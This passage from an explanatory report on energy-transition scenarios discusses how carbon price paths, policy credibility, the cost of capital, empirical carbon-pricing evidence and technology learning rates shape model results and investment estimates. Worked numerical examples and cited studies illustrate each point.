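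Developers might not build the same plants in STEPS and the NZE, even though running costs are similar. Capture saves $43 per megawatt-hour in STEPS and $69 in the NZE, compared with $16 in the CPS, so the case for capture equipment is much stronger in the NZE. A gas plant's running hours would also differ, because it competes with far more wind and solar power in the NZE.

### Why the path matters as well as the level

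The IEA assumes technical lifetimes of 45 to 60 years for existing fossil and nuclear plants, 50 for hydropower and about 25 for wind and solar. A coal plant that opens in 2026 could therefore still be running in the 2070s.

Closing a fossil plant takes a higher carbon price than preventing its construction. For example, coal in the United States cost $56 a tonne in 2024, or about $20 per megawatt-hour of electricity. Upkeep might add $10 and, for a new plant, construction another $28. If solar power costs $55, it is cheaper than a new coal plant at $58, even without a carbon price. But an existing coal plant costs only $30 to keep running, because its owner has already paid for construction, so replacing it with solar saves money only once the carbon price exceeds about $29 a tonne. These figures ignore the cost of covering the hours without sunshine, which would raise both thresholds. Researchers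 call this lock-in. Every fossil plant that opens while the carbon price is low makes later emissions cuts more expensive, or closes before it has paid for itself.

Two price paths with the same average can affect investment quite differently. Suppose one country charges $100 a tonne for twenty years, and another charges $20 for ten years and $180 for the next ten. To an investor with an 8 percent cost of capital who expects both governments to keep to these prices, the second path is equivalent to a constant price of only about $71, because the high charges come late. To an investor who looks only ten years ahead, it is equivalent to $20, and that investor's plant will already have been running for a decade when the price jumps.

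The IEA's published levelised costs also use fuel and carbon costs averaged over only the ten years after the date in question, according to its 2026 notes. For a European gas plant built in 2035, the STEPS carbon price in the 2025 edition would average roughly $100 over those ten years, if it rises evenly between the published dates. But the price reaches $174 in 2050, when the plant is fifteen years old. The plant's carbon cost is then about $24 per megawatt-hour higher than at the ten-year average price. A lender assessing whether the plant can repay its loan should look at the later years too.

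### Credibility and the value of waiting

A government can't bind its successors, so even a published carbon price path is uncertain. That uncertainty alone can deter an investment that would be profitable on average.

Suppose a developer can build a wind farm for $100 million. The farm's future earnings are worth $150 million today if the carbon price survives the next election, and $70 million if a new government abolishes it. With even odds, the expected value is $110 million, so building now yields an expected profit of $10 million. But the developer can wait a year and build only if the price survives. That gives an even chance of a $50 million profit, or $25 million on average, which is worth about $23 million today at an 8 percent discount rate, so waiting is better. If the earnings were certain to be worth $110 million, the developer would gain nothing by waiting and would build at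 once.

The GEC Model leaves this problem out almost entirely, because prices in the model never collapse after an investor builds a plant. Its electricity prices are always high enough for new plants to recover their full costs, and the IEA says its fuel price paths do not attempt to show the fluctuations of real markets.

The price of European carbon permits rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021. Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors*. Companies can keep unused permits for later years, so a shortage expected in the 2030s should raise the price today, provided that companies look that far ahead. Their model covers Europe's power sector and, in simpler form, heavy industry. They ran it once with perfect foresight and once with companies that plan ten years ahead and revise their plans every five years.

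Before 2018, permits cost less than €10, which was closer to the price in the short-sighted version. The price was €20 to €30 in 2019 and 2020, after a first reform tightened the emissions cap and provided for cancelling surplus permits. It reached €70 to €90 after the European Commission proposed a much tighter cap in 2021. Both later price levels fit the version with perfect foresight. The tighter caps alone would have raised the price much less if companies had stayed short-sighted, so Sitarz and colleagues conclude that the reforms also persuaded companies that the cap would last.

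The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The model shows that companies planning further ahead would explain the prices, but nobody observed their planning. Other things also changed in the same years. For example, gas became extremely expensive in 2021 and 2022, which favours coal and so raises demand for permits.

The researchers also tested a loss of trust. In their illustration, companies become short-sighted again in 2025 and the permit price drops below €30. Over the next ten years, yearly investment in onshore wind is a third of what it would be with perfect foresight, and coal plants run for much longer. The price did not fall that far in 2025, but the result shows how much a carbon market depends on what companies believe the law will be in fifteen years. Pahle, quoted by PIK, warned that a falling permit price can reflect companies' doubts about the cap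 as well as cheap emission cuts. This matters for the current revision of the EU's system. If governments loosen the cap to help industry, the price could fall by more than the extra permits alone would explain.

Speculation could also make permit prices more volatile. A World Economic Forum article (2026) points to price swings in wheat, oil and nickel, and argues that similar volatility in permits could discourage long-term investment and feed a backlash against carbon pricing. Sitarz and colleagues found only a small effect on the price level. When outside investors in their model bought 5 percent of the permits at auction, a share in line with their actual holdings, the price rose by less than €10. Speculation could still cause large swings around the average price.

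One remedy is a price floor, which Sitarz and colleagues suggest exploring. In the wind farm example, a floor that raised the value of the bad outcome from $70 million to $98 million would make building now the best choice, even if the good outcome remained uncertain.

### How the cost of capital blunts a carbon price

Solar panels and wind turbines cost a lot to build and little to run, while much of a gas plant's cost is fuel. Expensive finance therefore raises the cost of solar and wind power more than that of gas power. One example is the solar plant in the first section, which costs $1,000 and produces two megawatt-hours a year, compared with a gas plant that costs the same per kilowatt, runs for 5,000 hours a year and uses $25 of fuel per megawatt-hour. Both plants last 25 years.

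| Cost of capital | Solar, dollars per MWh | Gas without a carbon price, dollars per MWh | Carbon price at which they cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 39 | None needed |
| 10% | 55 | 47 | $24 |
| 15% | 77 | 56 | $65 |

*The role of capital costs in decarbonizing the electricity sector* (Hirth and Steckel, 2016) found the same effect in a full model of a power system. With a carbon price of $50 and a cost of capital of 3 percent, renewables supplied 40 percent of electricity in the cheapest mix. At 15 percent, the same carbon price brought in almost no renewables and barely reduced emissions. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper since then, so those shares are out of date, but a high cost of capital still weakens the effect of a carbon price. This particularly affects poorer countries, where finance tends to cost more. The NZE also gives these countries the lowest carbon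 prices, so they have to rely more on regulation or cheap loans to cut emissions.

The IEA assumes a cost of capital of 4 to 7 percent for onshore wind and large solar plants, and 8 to 9 percent for coal, gas and nuclear plants. The wind and solar figures come from market data and surveys, and presumably reflect in part long-term contracts that guarantee a price for the electricity. A wind farm that relied on a volatile carbon price for part of its revenue would probably have a higher cost of capital. If a government replaced such contracts with a carbon price, that price might need to be higher than the estimate from a model with fixed capital costs.

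### What carbon prices have done so far

The most thorough summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis in *Nature Communications* by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024). They used machine learning to help screen nearly 17,000 articles and found 80 that estimated the causal effect of an actual carbon pricing scheme on emissions. Those articles contain 483 estimates for 21 schemes. A typical study compares companies, regions or countries that face a carbon price with similar ones that do not.

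On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4 percent compared with what they would otherwise have been. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect more often than those that don't, and correcting for this lowers the average to 6.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.6 to 8.1. At least 17 of the schemes had a statistically significant effect. Without the correction, the estimated reduction is 7.3 percent for the EU's trading system and 5.4 percent for British Columbia's carbon tax.

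Green (2021), in *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?*, reviewed 37 studies and found reductions of generally 0 to 2 percent a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues say their meta-analysis found substantially larger reductions, and they criticise Green's review for not explaining how it combined the studies. Part of the disagreement may arise because Green's figures are yearly and theirs are totals. A reduction of 1 percent a year adds up to about 7 percent after seven years, close to the meta-analysis's figure for Europe.

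Schemes with higher prices did not cut emissions more. China's pilot schemes reduced emissions by 13.1 percent at average prices below $8 a tonne, while the EU's average price was $20 during the periods studied. Cutting emissions is probably cheaper in China, and fuel taxes and other policies in Europe had already led to some of the easier cuts. A new scheme can also signal that the government is serious about emissions, whatever the price. In the north-eastern United States, where the price was only $3, a shale gas boom was displacing coal regardless of the carbon price.

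The price level may still matter. About 91 percent of the variation in prices was between schemes and only 9 percent within them, so the data reveal little about what happens when one country raises its price. Studies of fuel prices are a better guide, and they find that a 1 percent price increase reduces consumption by 0.31 to 0.85 percent in the long run. A carbon price of $100 a tonne adds about 23 cents to a litre of petrol. If petrol costs $1.80 a litre, that is a 13 percent increase, and drivers would eventually use 4 to 11 percent less.

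The main weakness of this evidence for checking net-zero scenarios is that it comes from low prices. Fewer than ten of the studies cover schemes with an average price above $30. PIK's *Carbon pricing works*, a summary of the research, cautions that it does not yet take account of the recent steep rise in prices. A 7 percent cut at $20 does not show what would happen at $250. The evidence also mostly concerns the early years of a scheme, when companies can change how they run their equipment more easily than they can replace it. Studies of longer periods find larger reductions, by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra year, as one would expect if investment responds slowly.

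### Britain's coal plants

Britain is the clearest case of a carbon price changing a power system. In April 2013, the United Kingdom added a tax called the Carbon Price Support to the EU permit price, for power stations only. It began at about £5 a tonne and reached £18 in 2015. In 2016, when the gap was widest, British generators paid about five times as much for carbon as generators on the continent. Coal's share of British electricity fell from 40 percent in 2012 to 7 percent in 2017.

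To find out how much of this was due to the tax, Leroutier (2021), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, built a "synthetic" United Kingdom. This is a weighted average of other EU countries that closely matched British power-sector emissions per person before 2013. Ireland makes up 49 percent of it, Slovakia 26 percent and the Netherlands 14 percent, with small shares for Finland and the Czech Republic. Like the United Kingdom, all five were subject to the EU permit market and air-quality rules, but they were not subject to the British tax.

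From 2013 to 2017, British power-sector emissions were on average 20.5 to 26 percent lower each year than in the synthetic country, a total reduction of 143 to 191 million tonnes. The upper figures apply if the tax caused the entire gap. The lower figures allow for other British policies introduced around the same time, including a subsidy for converting coal plants to burn biomass, and for emissions that may have moved abroad with imported electricity. The journal version, *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization* (2022), reports the same range.

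Leroutier attributes about a third of the lower figure to plants that stayed open and emitted less, probably because gas replaced coal in the running order. Another third came from the closure of several high-emitting plants. The last third came from plants already at risk from European air-quality rules, which responded differently because they also faced a high carbon price. An earlier estimate of the reduction, which counted only short-term switching from coal to gas, was just 26 million tonnes from 2013 to 2016. A model or study that counts only changes in the running order would therefore miss much of the effect.

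The study is limited because it matches only one country over eight years, and Ireland makes up nearly half of the comparison. A second version, using less precise data going back to 1990, selects different countries for the comparison but gives a very similar result.

The tax was less successful at providing the "support and certainty for low-carbon investment" that the government had announced. The government planned for the total carbon price to reach £30 by 2020, but in 2014, after businesses complained about electricity costs, it froze the tax at £18 for the rest of the decade. New wind and solar farms relied on separate contracts that guaranteed their prices, and few of the projects with these contracts were running by 2017. Britain therefore provides much better evidence that a carbon price closes existing plants than that it gets new ones built.

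Other countries may not get the same result from a price of that size. Misum's *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization in the UK* suggests that several could, citing idle gas plants in many European countries and air-quality rules that are making coal less competitive. A country without spare gas plants would have to build replacement capacity first, and its coal plants could pass much of the tax on to customers until then.

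### Do models overrate prices?

Critics argue that models rely too much on carbon prices. They say governments have found it hard to raise these prices very far, and that a price alone may not attract investment in immature technologies. Much of the change so far, such as the spread of solar panels and electric cars, owes a good deal to subsidies, standards and guaranteed contracts. If the critics are right, a model that reaches net zero with a carbon price of $1,000 relies on a policy that no government is likely to adopt.

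The modellers reply that the carbon price is a shadow price, which stands for any policy with the same effect on emissions. That is a good answer to the objection that nobody will pass a $1,000 tax, but a less convincing defence of the energy mix the model calculates, because policies that cut emissions equally lead to different plants being built. A uniform price brings about the cheapest cuts anywhere in the economy, whereas a standard for cars changes only cars. Sognnaes and colleagues found that models exaggerate carbon capture when they replace actual policies with a single price.

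Policies that achieve the same emissions can also distribute profits differently. In the example at the start of this section, a carbon price of $70 raises the price of electricity by $23 in the hours when gas sets it, which benefits the owner of an existing nuclear plant. If a subsidy achieves the same emissions by adding wind farms, it pushes the electricity price down and the same owner loses money. A bank that takes an emissions path from a scenario and assumes that a tax produced it may therefore expect some of its borrowers to gain when they will lose, or the reverse.

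Prices and regulation seem to work best together. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. It looked for sudden drops in emissions that comparable countries did not share, then checked which policies had come into force at about that time. It found 63 successful interventions, most of them combinations of policies. Bans and subsidies rarely produced a large drop without a tax or another price incentive, while taxation was the main instrument that could also work alone. The method favours policies that act quickly, so it probably understates the effect of subsidies that build up an industry over ten or twenty years. Even so, 63 successes out of 1,500 policies is a low rate, and scenario modellers usually assume that a policy works once a government has adopted it.

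## How do learning rates drive the results?

A carbon price makes fossil fuels more expensive, while learning makes their competitors cheaper. For solar power, the effect of learning has been very large. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'* cites figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) that put the average cost of building a solar plant at $708 per kilowatt in 2024, down 87 percent from 2010. A 2010 projection that the cost would halve by 2024 would have been almost four times too high.

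### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Economists write this as:

cost = *C* × *X*^(−*b*)

*X* is cumulative production, *C* the cost of the first unit, and *b* a number that sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling *X* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so:

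learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*)

If *b* is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, and the learning rate is 20 percent. A tenfold rise in production is about 3.3 doublings, and a hundredfold rise is about 6.6.

| Learning rate | *b* | Cost after a tenfold rise, share of start | Cost after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 70% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 48% | 23% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 31% | 9% |

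Scenarios to 2050 can include large growth in young technologies such as electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. With that much growth, a modest difference in the assumed learning rate can determine which technology a model selects.

Under this law, costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production, however long it takes, so they fall quickly only while production grows quickly. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026) puts new solar installations in 2025 at 698 gigawatts and the world total at just under 3,000. If installations stayed at 700 gigawatts a year, the next doubling would take a little over four years and the one after that more than eight. Growth in annual installations has already slowed, from 93 percent in 2023 to 16 percent in 2025.

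### What the measured rates measure

ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap, calculates a learning rate of 26 percent for solar modules from 1976 to 2025, up from 24.9 percent two editions earlier. Part of the increase comes from a slump in prices in 2023 and 2024, when factories could make far more modules than customers were buying. The roadmap tracks selling prices, so manufacturers selling at a loss can raise the calculated learning rate even if production costs haven't fallen. Prices then rose by about 9 percent in 2025 after the Chinese government intervened in the market.

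Batteries have a similar record. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds a 28 percent fall in cost per doubling. It also mentions a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which implied that battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024.

The learning rate for wind is harder to estimate. A 2015 review by Edward Rubin and colleagues found published rates for onshore wind ranging from minus 11 to 32 percent, with an average of 12. The result depends heavily on whether the researcher measures the cost of a turbine or the cost of its electricity, because longer blades and taller towers get more electricity from each kilowatt of capacity. Location also affects the cost of electricity. According to BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026), the cost of onshore wind power fell by 4 percent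 outside China in 2025, but the global benchmark rose by 2 percent because Chinese developers had built in less windy places.

A National Academies workshop summary lists American and French nuclear reactors among its cases of "negative learning", in which costs rose as builders gained experience. A common explanation for the contrast with solar is that factories make millions of identical panels, while each reactor is a large construction project with its own site, design changes and regulator. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) notes that modular technologies do tend to improve faster, but that modularity accounts for only a small fraction of the differences in how fast technologies improve.

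### Costs fixed in advance, or falling as the model builds

Modellers represent learning either by fixing a technology's cost for every year in advance, perhaps using a learning curve outside the model, or by letting the cost fall as the model builds more of the technology. GCAM and MESSAGEix generally use the first method, while REMIND uses the second for technologies such as solar panels, wind turbines and batteries.

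Costs fixed in advance are simple to use, but they can contradict the rest of the scenario. If the modeller assumes cheap solar panels in 2050 and the model builds hardly any, the scenario contains a cost decline without the production that should have caused it. Fixed costs can also favour delay. If panels will be 40 percent cheaper in 2040 regardless of how many are built before then, a cost-minimising model with perfect foresight may postpone building them.

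When deployment lowers costs, early investment can pay for itself. Suppose gas power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and a new technology costs $75, with a learning rate of 20 percent. The new technology has generated 1 billion megawatt-hours so far. The world needs 7 billion megawatt-hours of electricity in each of two periods, and costs change only between periods. In the second period, the model uses whichever option is cheaper.

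| New technology in the first period, billion MWh | Its cost in the second period, dollars per MWh | Total cost of both periods, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 840 |
| 1 | 60 | 855 |
| 3 | 48 | 801 |
| 5 | 42 | 790 |
| 7 | 38 | 794 |

The best plan uses 5 billion megawatt-hours of the new technology at a loss in the first period and recovers the money in the second. But if a solver starts with all gas and tries a small amount of the new technology, the total cost rises. The solver may then keep the all-gas plan, which costs $50 billion more than the best one. Such a problem is called non-convex, meaning roughly that it can have several low points and no simple way to tell which is lowest. *Broad ranges of investment configurations for renewable power systems* gives this difficulty as the reason researchers typically fix technology costs outside the model and test a range around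 them, commonly between ±20 and ±65 percent.

Discounting can reverse the result. If the periods are 25 years apart and the discount rate is 5 percent, all gas costs about $545 billion and the plan with 5 billion megawatt-hours costs about $580 billion. The learning rate is the same, but the savings come so late that discounting removes most of their value.

The example also assumes that a single planner pays for the early units and receives the later savings. In a real market, competitors copy designs and hire away engineers, so a company that expects rivals to get most of the benefit will build gas plants instead. A model with perfect foresight and deployment-driven learning may therefore show a technology taking off without support when no real company would pay for the first few doublings.

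Even the starting costs differ among models. Krey, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Looking under the hood*, compared the power-sector assumptions of 15 global and national models and found large differences in both base-year and future costs. Costs in the wider literature varied by about as much. Models also represent technologies differently, which makes it hard to give them all the same numbers. One model's "solar plant" might include a grid connection that another counts separately. Krey and colleagues recommend that modelling teams publish their cost figures with exact definitions so that others can debate them.

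*The future arrived early* (pv magazine, 2025) describes a review of 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios, which found that cost projections for solar, wind and batteries were higher than actual costs.

### How a model can cancel its own learning rate

Cost floors, growth limits and grid-integration costs can each keep a technology expensive in a model's results, even if the model's documentation lists a high learning rate.

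A cost floor is the lowest cost the modeller allows a technology to reach. Suppose a solar plant costs $700 per kilowatt. After a tenfold rise in solar capacity, a learning rate of 20 percent would bring the cost to about $330, and one of 26 percent to about $260. With a floor of $400, both rates give $400, so by then the choice between them doesn't affect the cost.

Cost floors have a sensible rationale, because glass, aluminium, silver and labour don't get 26 percent cheaper each time the solar industry doubles. At ITRPV's price of 9 cents a watt, modules also make up only about 13 percent of the cost of a solar plant, so cheaper modules can't cut the total by more than that. Anyone who applies the module learning rate to the whole plant assumes that installers, inverter makers and grid companies learn equally fast. But the floors modellers have chosen have a poor record. Way and colleagues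 collected floors for solar systems reported between 1997 and 2020 and found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no empirical evidence for such floors and don't use them.

Growth limits cap how much the model can build each year. They prevent absurd results, since a model with perfect foresight and cheap future solar might otherwise build the whole world's supply in five years. They also limit the number of doublings. Suppose the modeller allows 1,000 gigawatts of new solar a year. Capacity then grows from 3,000 gigawatts to 28,000 by 2050, and a learning rate of 20 percent brings the cost down to 49 percent of today's. If the limit is 500 gigawatts a year, the model needs a learning rate of 26 percent to reach the same cost. (The world already installs nearly 700.)

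Grid-integration costs are the costs of turning variable output into a reliable supply, including storage, backup plants and transmission lines. They usually rise with the share of wind and solar. If solar power gets cheaper by $15 per megawatt-hour but the cost of integrating the next plant rises by the same amount, that plant is no more competitive in the model than before.

High integration costs have become a more realistic assumption for grids and a less realistic one for storage. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) reports that in a growing number of markets, the bottleneck has moved from the cost of modules to permits, grid connections and the risk of negative prices. BloombergNEF found that the cost of a four-hour battery project fell by 27 percent in 2025. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026),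 an IRENA report, puts the average cost of solar power at $44 per megawatt-hour and that of round-the-clock power from the best sites with storage at below $85. BloombergNEF's benchmark for a new gas plant is $102. An integration penalty estimated when batteries cost several times as much is therefore out of date for covering the night, but not necessarily for covering a dark, windless fortnight in January.

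Creutzig, Agoston and colleagues (2017), in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, examined why models, like the IEA's outlooks, had consistently projected too little solar. The IPCC's fifth assessment had stressed bioenergy and carbon capture, and did not single out solar as strategically important. Creutzig and colleagues found that fast learning and solar-specific support policies had been crucial to solar's growth, and argued that it could supply 30 to 50 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. Earlier projections had put that share at 5 to 17 percent, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Growth of Solar Energy Underestimated*.

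### An energy system priced with learning curves

Way and colleagues, a group at Oxford, dropped the floors and growth limits altogether. Their method starts from Wright's law and adds a random shock each year:

change in log cost = −*b* × change in log cumulative production + this year's shock + 0.19 × last year's shock

The group estimates *b* and the typical size of the shocks from each technology's history. The term with 0.19 lets one year's shock carry over slightly into the next. Running the equation many times gives a range of future costs, which is wide for technologies with short or erratic records. Coal, oil and gas have shown no lasting price trend in 140 years, so the group uses a different equation for them, in which prices fluctuate but drift back towards their long-run average.

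Researchers had earlier back-tested the method with data on 50 technologies. They picked past dates and, using only the cost data available at the time, made roughly 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The actual errors were about as large as the method had predicted, which is much stronger support than most energy models have. However, the forecasts used actual later production as an input, so the back-test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted production.

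Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models of how fast solar investment costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and no projection reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, which adds up to 80 percent over the decade, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

They then priced three pathways to 2070 that deliver the same energy services, with demand growing by 2 percent a year. In Fast Transition, solar, wind and batteries keep growing at slightly below their long-run rates for about a decade, electrolysers keep up their growth for two decades, and fossil fuels are nearly gone by 2050. In Slow Transition, growth in clean technologies slows immediately, and fossil fuels last until about 2070. In No Transition, the energy system stays much as it is for decades. The researchers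 wrote these deployment paths themselves, so their model doesn't choose among technologies.

Fast Transition is the cheapest pathway. Its expected cost in 2050 is about $5.9 trillion a year, compared with $6.3 trillion for No Transition. Its grids cost $140 billion a year more, but it saves more than that on energy. Over the whole period, the expected saving is about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 percent and $5 trillion at 5 percent, not counting avoided climate damage. Fast Transition has around an 80 percent chance of being cheaper than No Transition, whatever the discount rate. Slow Transition saves less because the world buys fossil fuels for longer and gets the cheap energy later. Another pathway, which replaces fossil fuels mainly with nuclear power, costs $25 trillion more than No Transition at a discount rate of 1.4 percent.

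Energy costs around $6 trillion a year, so the estimated $12 trillion saving from a fast transition is only about 5 percent of the discounted total. A fast transition therefore probably costs about the same as no transition, or somewhat less. Even this more cautious reading contradicts the common assumption that a fast transition must be very expensive.

### Objections, and what has happened since

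A fair criticism of the study is that it assumes solar and wind will keep growing at close to their historical rates. That growth makes them cheap, but permits, grids and politics may prevent it. Way and colleagues accept that they don't forecast deployment, and say that staying on these growth paths for the next decade will probably require policies that stimulate demand.

Members of the same Oxford group have since tried to forecast deployment too. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted growth curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They forecast that solar will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a median of about 85,000, similar to all the useful energy people consume today. They conclude that even the most aggressive IPCC, IEA and NGFS scenarios are too pessimistic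 about solar. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) work from the experience of individual countries instead, and stress that wind and solar still need to accelerate to meet climate goals.

The Oxford range for solar is so wide that the two positions may not conflict much. It runs from a little over half of the electricity the world generates now to about nine times as much. A planner should be wary of quoting the median alone.

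A less obvious weakness is the cost measure. Way and colleagues apply their curves to levelised costs, which include interest, and count it as an advantage that the curves capture past changes in interest rates. But rates fell for much of the period in which solar and wind grew, so fitting a curve to those years counts cheaper loans as learning and projects that loans will keep getting cheaper. Dardour and colleagues say that the cost of capital has replaced the technology as the binding constraint in many markets.

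Electrolysers are another weak point, because Fast Transition relies on them for industry and backup power, and their cost record is short and volatile. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that projected costs also depend on whether the modeller assumes one learning curve for all electrolyser designs or a separate curve for each, and whether the modeller assumes that Chinese experience lowers costs in Europe. Different defensible choices give materially different costs at the same learning rate.

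Way and colleagues also concede that competition from renewables may push fossil fuel prices down, which would shrink the savings. In 2025, BloombergNEF's benchmark cost rose by 6 percent for solar, 12 percent for offshore wind and 16 percent for new gas plants, whose equipment had become more expensive. Way and colleagues' method allows for random shocks, so one year of rising solar costs doesn't refute it. BloombergNEF still expects solar power to get 30 percent cheaper by 2035. If the world keeps installing 700 gigawatts of solar a year, that drop corresponds to a learning rate of about 19 percent, and a rate of 26 percent would make solar power about 40 percent cheaper.

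### Does building more cause the fall?

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), Nordhaus argues that measured learning rates are generally too high, because costs also fall for reasons unrelated to an industry's own output. Solar manufacturers, for example, benefited from decades of silicon research for computer chips. Such outside progress makes panels cheaper, so people buy more of them. Costs then fall as cumulative production rises, even if manufacturers learn nothing from making panels.

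When production grows steadily, the size of the error is easy to work out:

measured *b* = true *b* + yearly rate of outside progress ÷ yearly growth rate of cumulative production

Suppose the true learning rate is 10 percent, progress unrelated to production lowers costs by 4 percent a year, and cumulative production grows by 30 percent a year. An estimate based only on cost and production would give a learning rate of 19 percent. With no true learning, the estimate would still be 10 percent.

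This error doesn't affect the forecast as long as the trends continue. After ten more years of 30 percent annual growth, the cost is 45 percent of its starting level, as the 19 percent curve predicts. But if a policy raises growth to 60 percent a year, the curve predicts a fall to 24 percent of the starting cost, while the true figure is 33 percent. An optimising model changes the pace of deployment, so it will overvalue early investment, especially in the technologies with the most inflated learning rates.

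Way and colleagues reply that experience is a proxy for other causes, such as research and general effort. They repeated their analysis with a version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much is built, and reached similar conclusions. This is a good defence of the claim that a fast transition would be cheap. It doesn't support the argument that one country's purchases make panels cheaper for everyone else, because under Moore's law purchases have no effect on costs.

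*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts and models with actual costs in 2019 for six energy technologies. The model forecasts were made from various past years, using either Wright's law or Moore's law. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central estimates were closer. But both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, whereas if Nordhaus is right, one might expect forecasts based on learning curves to have been too optimistic.

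The two results are compatible, since the bias Nordhaus describes concerns what extra deployment would achieve, while Meng and colleagues tested forecasts against what did happen. The sample in the Meng study is small. CMCC, an institute involved in the study, cautions in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the horizon was ten years at most and that the technologies were correlated, so a single good decade for clean energy could explain much of the result.

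Experts may still be useful for technologies with no track record, if researchers ask them about the design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site, and researchers convert the ratings into a range of learning rates. When the method's developers checked it against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100 percent of actual costs overlapped with the projected ranges.

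### Learning and the carbon price

Faster learning lowers the carbon price needed to meet a target. In the two-period example, the new technology costs $75 per megawatt-hour and gas costs $60. If the gas plant emits 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a carbon price of about $45 a tonne makes their costs equal. After one doubling at a learning rate of 10 percent, the new technology costs $67.50, and the carbon price required falls to $23. At a learning rate of 20 percent, it costs $60 and matches gas without a carbon price.

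An early carbon price can also start the deployment that produces the learning. If the government charges slightly more than $45 in the first period, companies build the new technology throughout, and by the second period it costs $38. The government could then abolish the charge and companies would still prefer the new technology. Under Hotelling's rule the carbon price is lowest at the start, which is when this technology most needs help. If deployment does lower costs, that is a reason to cut emissions early, and the simple rule leaves it out.

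However, a carbon price is a poorly targeted way to encourage learning. At $45 a tonne, many companies would first cut emissions in ways that produce little learning, such as running existing gas plants instead of coal plants. A subsidy of $15 per megawatt-hour for the new technology would start the same decline in its cost without raising the price of other electricity, though taxpayers would have to pay for it. Solar's history is closer to the subsidy case, since support aimed at solar drove much of its early fall in cost.

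Subsidies and learning don't remove the need for a carbon price, because cheap solar power doesn't close coal plants by itself. In Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, Creutzig warns that fossil fuels and renewables could coexist for decades unless governments act against coal, oil and gas, and recommends carbon taxes to complement support for solar. Way and colleagues also expect full decarbonisation to require policies that discourage fossil fuels, even though market forces favour most of their Fast Transition.

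In a net-zero scenario, faster learning in solar may lower the total cost substantially but barely change the carbon price. The carbon price is a shadow price, equal to the cost of eliminating the last tonne of emissions, which may come from an aircraft or a cement works. If airlines replace kerosene with fuel made from hydrogen, cheap solar power lowers that cost, because electricity makes up about 60 percent of the cost of hydrogen from electrolysers. Halving the price of electricity would then make the hydrogen about 30 percent cheaper. But if the model offsets the last tonne by growing crops, burning them and burying the carbon dioxide, cheaper solar panels have little effect on the carbon price.

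## How much investment do the pathways call for, and in what?

A scenario's investment figure is the cost of each type of equipment multiplied by the number the world buys, added up across all types. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* estimates that companies, households and governments will invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026. A net-zero pathway needs more, and how much more depends partly on whether electric cars count as energy equipment.

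### What counts

Investment is money spent on things that last for years, such as oil wells, power stations, transmission lines and batteries. Fuel purchases and operators' wages don't count. This definition works well enough for energy supply, but it is harder to apply to cars, boilers and buildings, which use energy although people buy them mainly for other reasons.

Suppose an electric car costs $35,000 and a similar petrol car costs $30,000. A statistician could count either the $5,000 premium or the full $35,000 as investment. If drivers buy 50 million electric cars in a year, the first method gives $250 billion and the second gives $1.75 trillion. If the premium then shrinks to $1,000, the first figure falls to $50 billion, even though drivers still buy 50 million electric cars.

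Guo, Bertram and colleagues (2025), in *Energy investments in the NGFS long-term scenarios phase V*, show how much this matters. Their estimates of spending on energy-using equipment in 2025 run from $300 billion, in the IEA's data and in MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, to $1 trillion in REMIND-MAgPIE and GCAM. The lower figure covers the additional cost of efficient equipment, while the higher one also includes the full price of electric vehicles. It double-counts about $100 billion, because the efficiency figure already contains part of the cost of those vehicles. (All of Guo and colleagues' figures are in 2010 dollars, so they would be over 40 percent higher in today's money.)

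The full price of an electric car is the better measure for a bank that finances car loans or car factories, but it overstates the cost of the transition because most buyers would otherwise have bought a petrol car.

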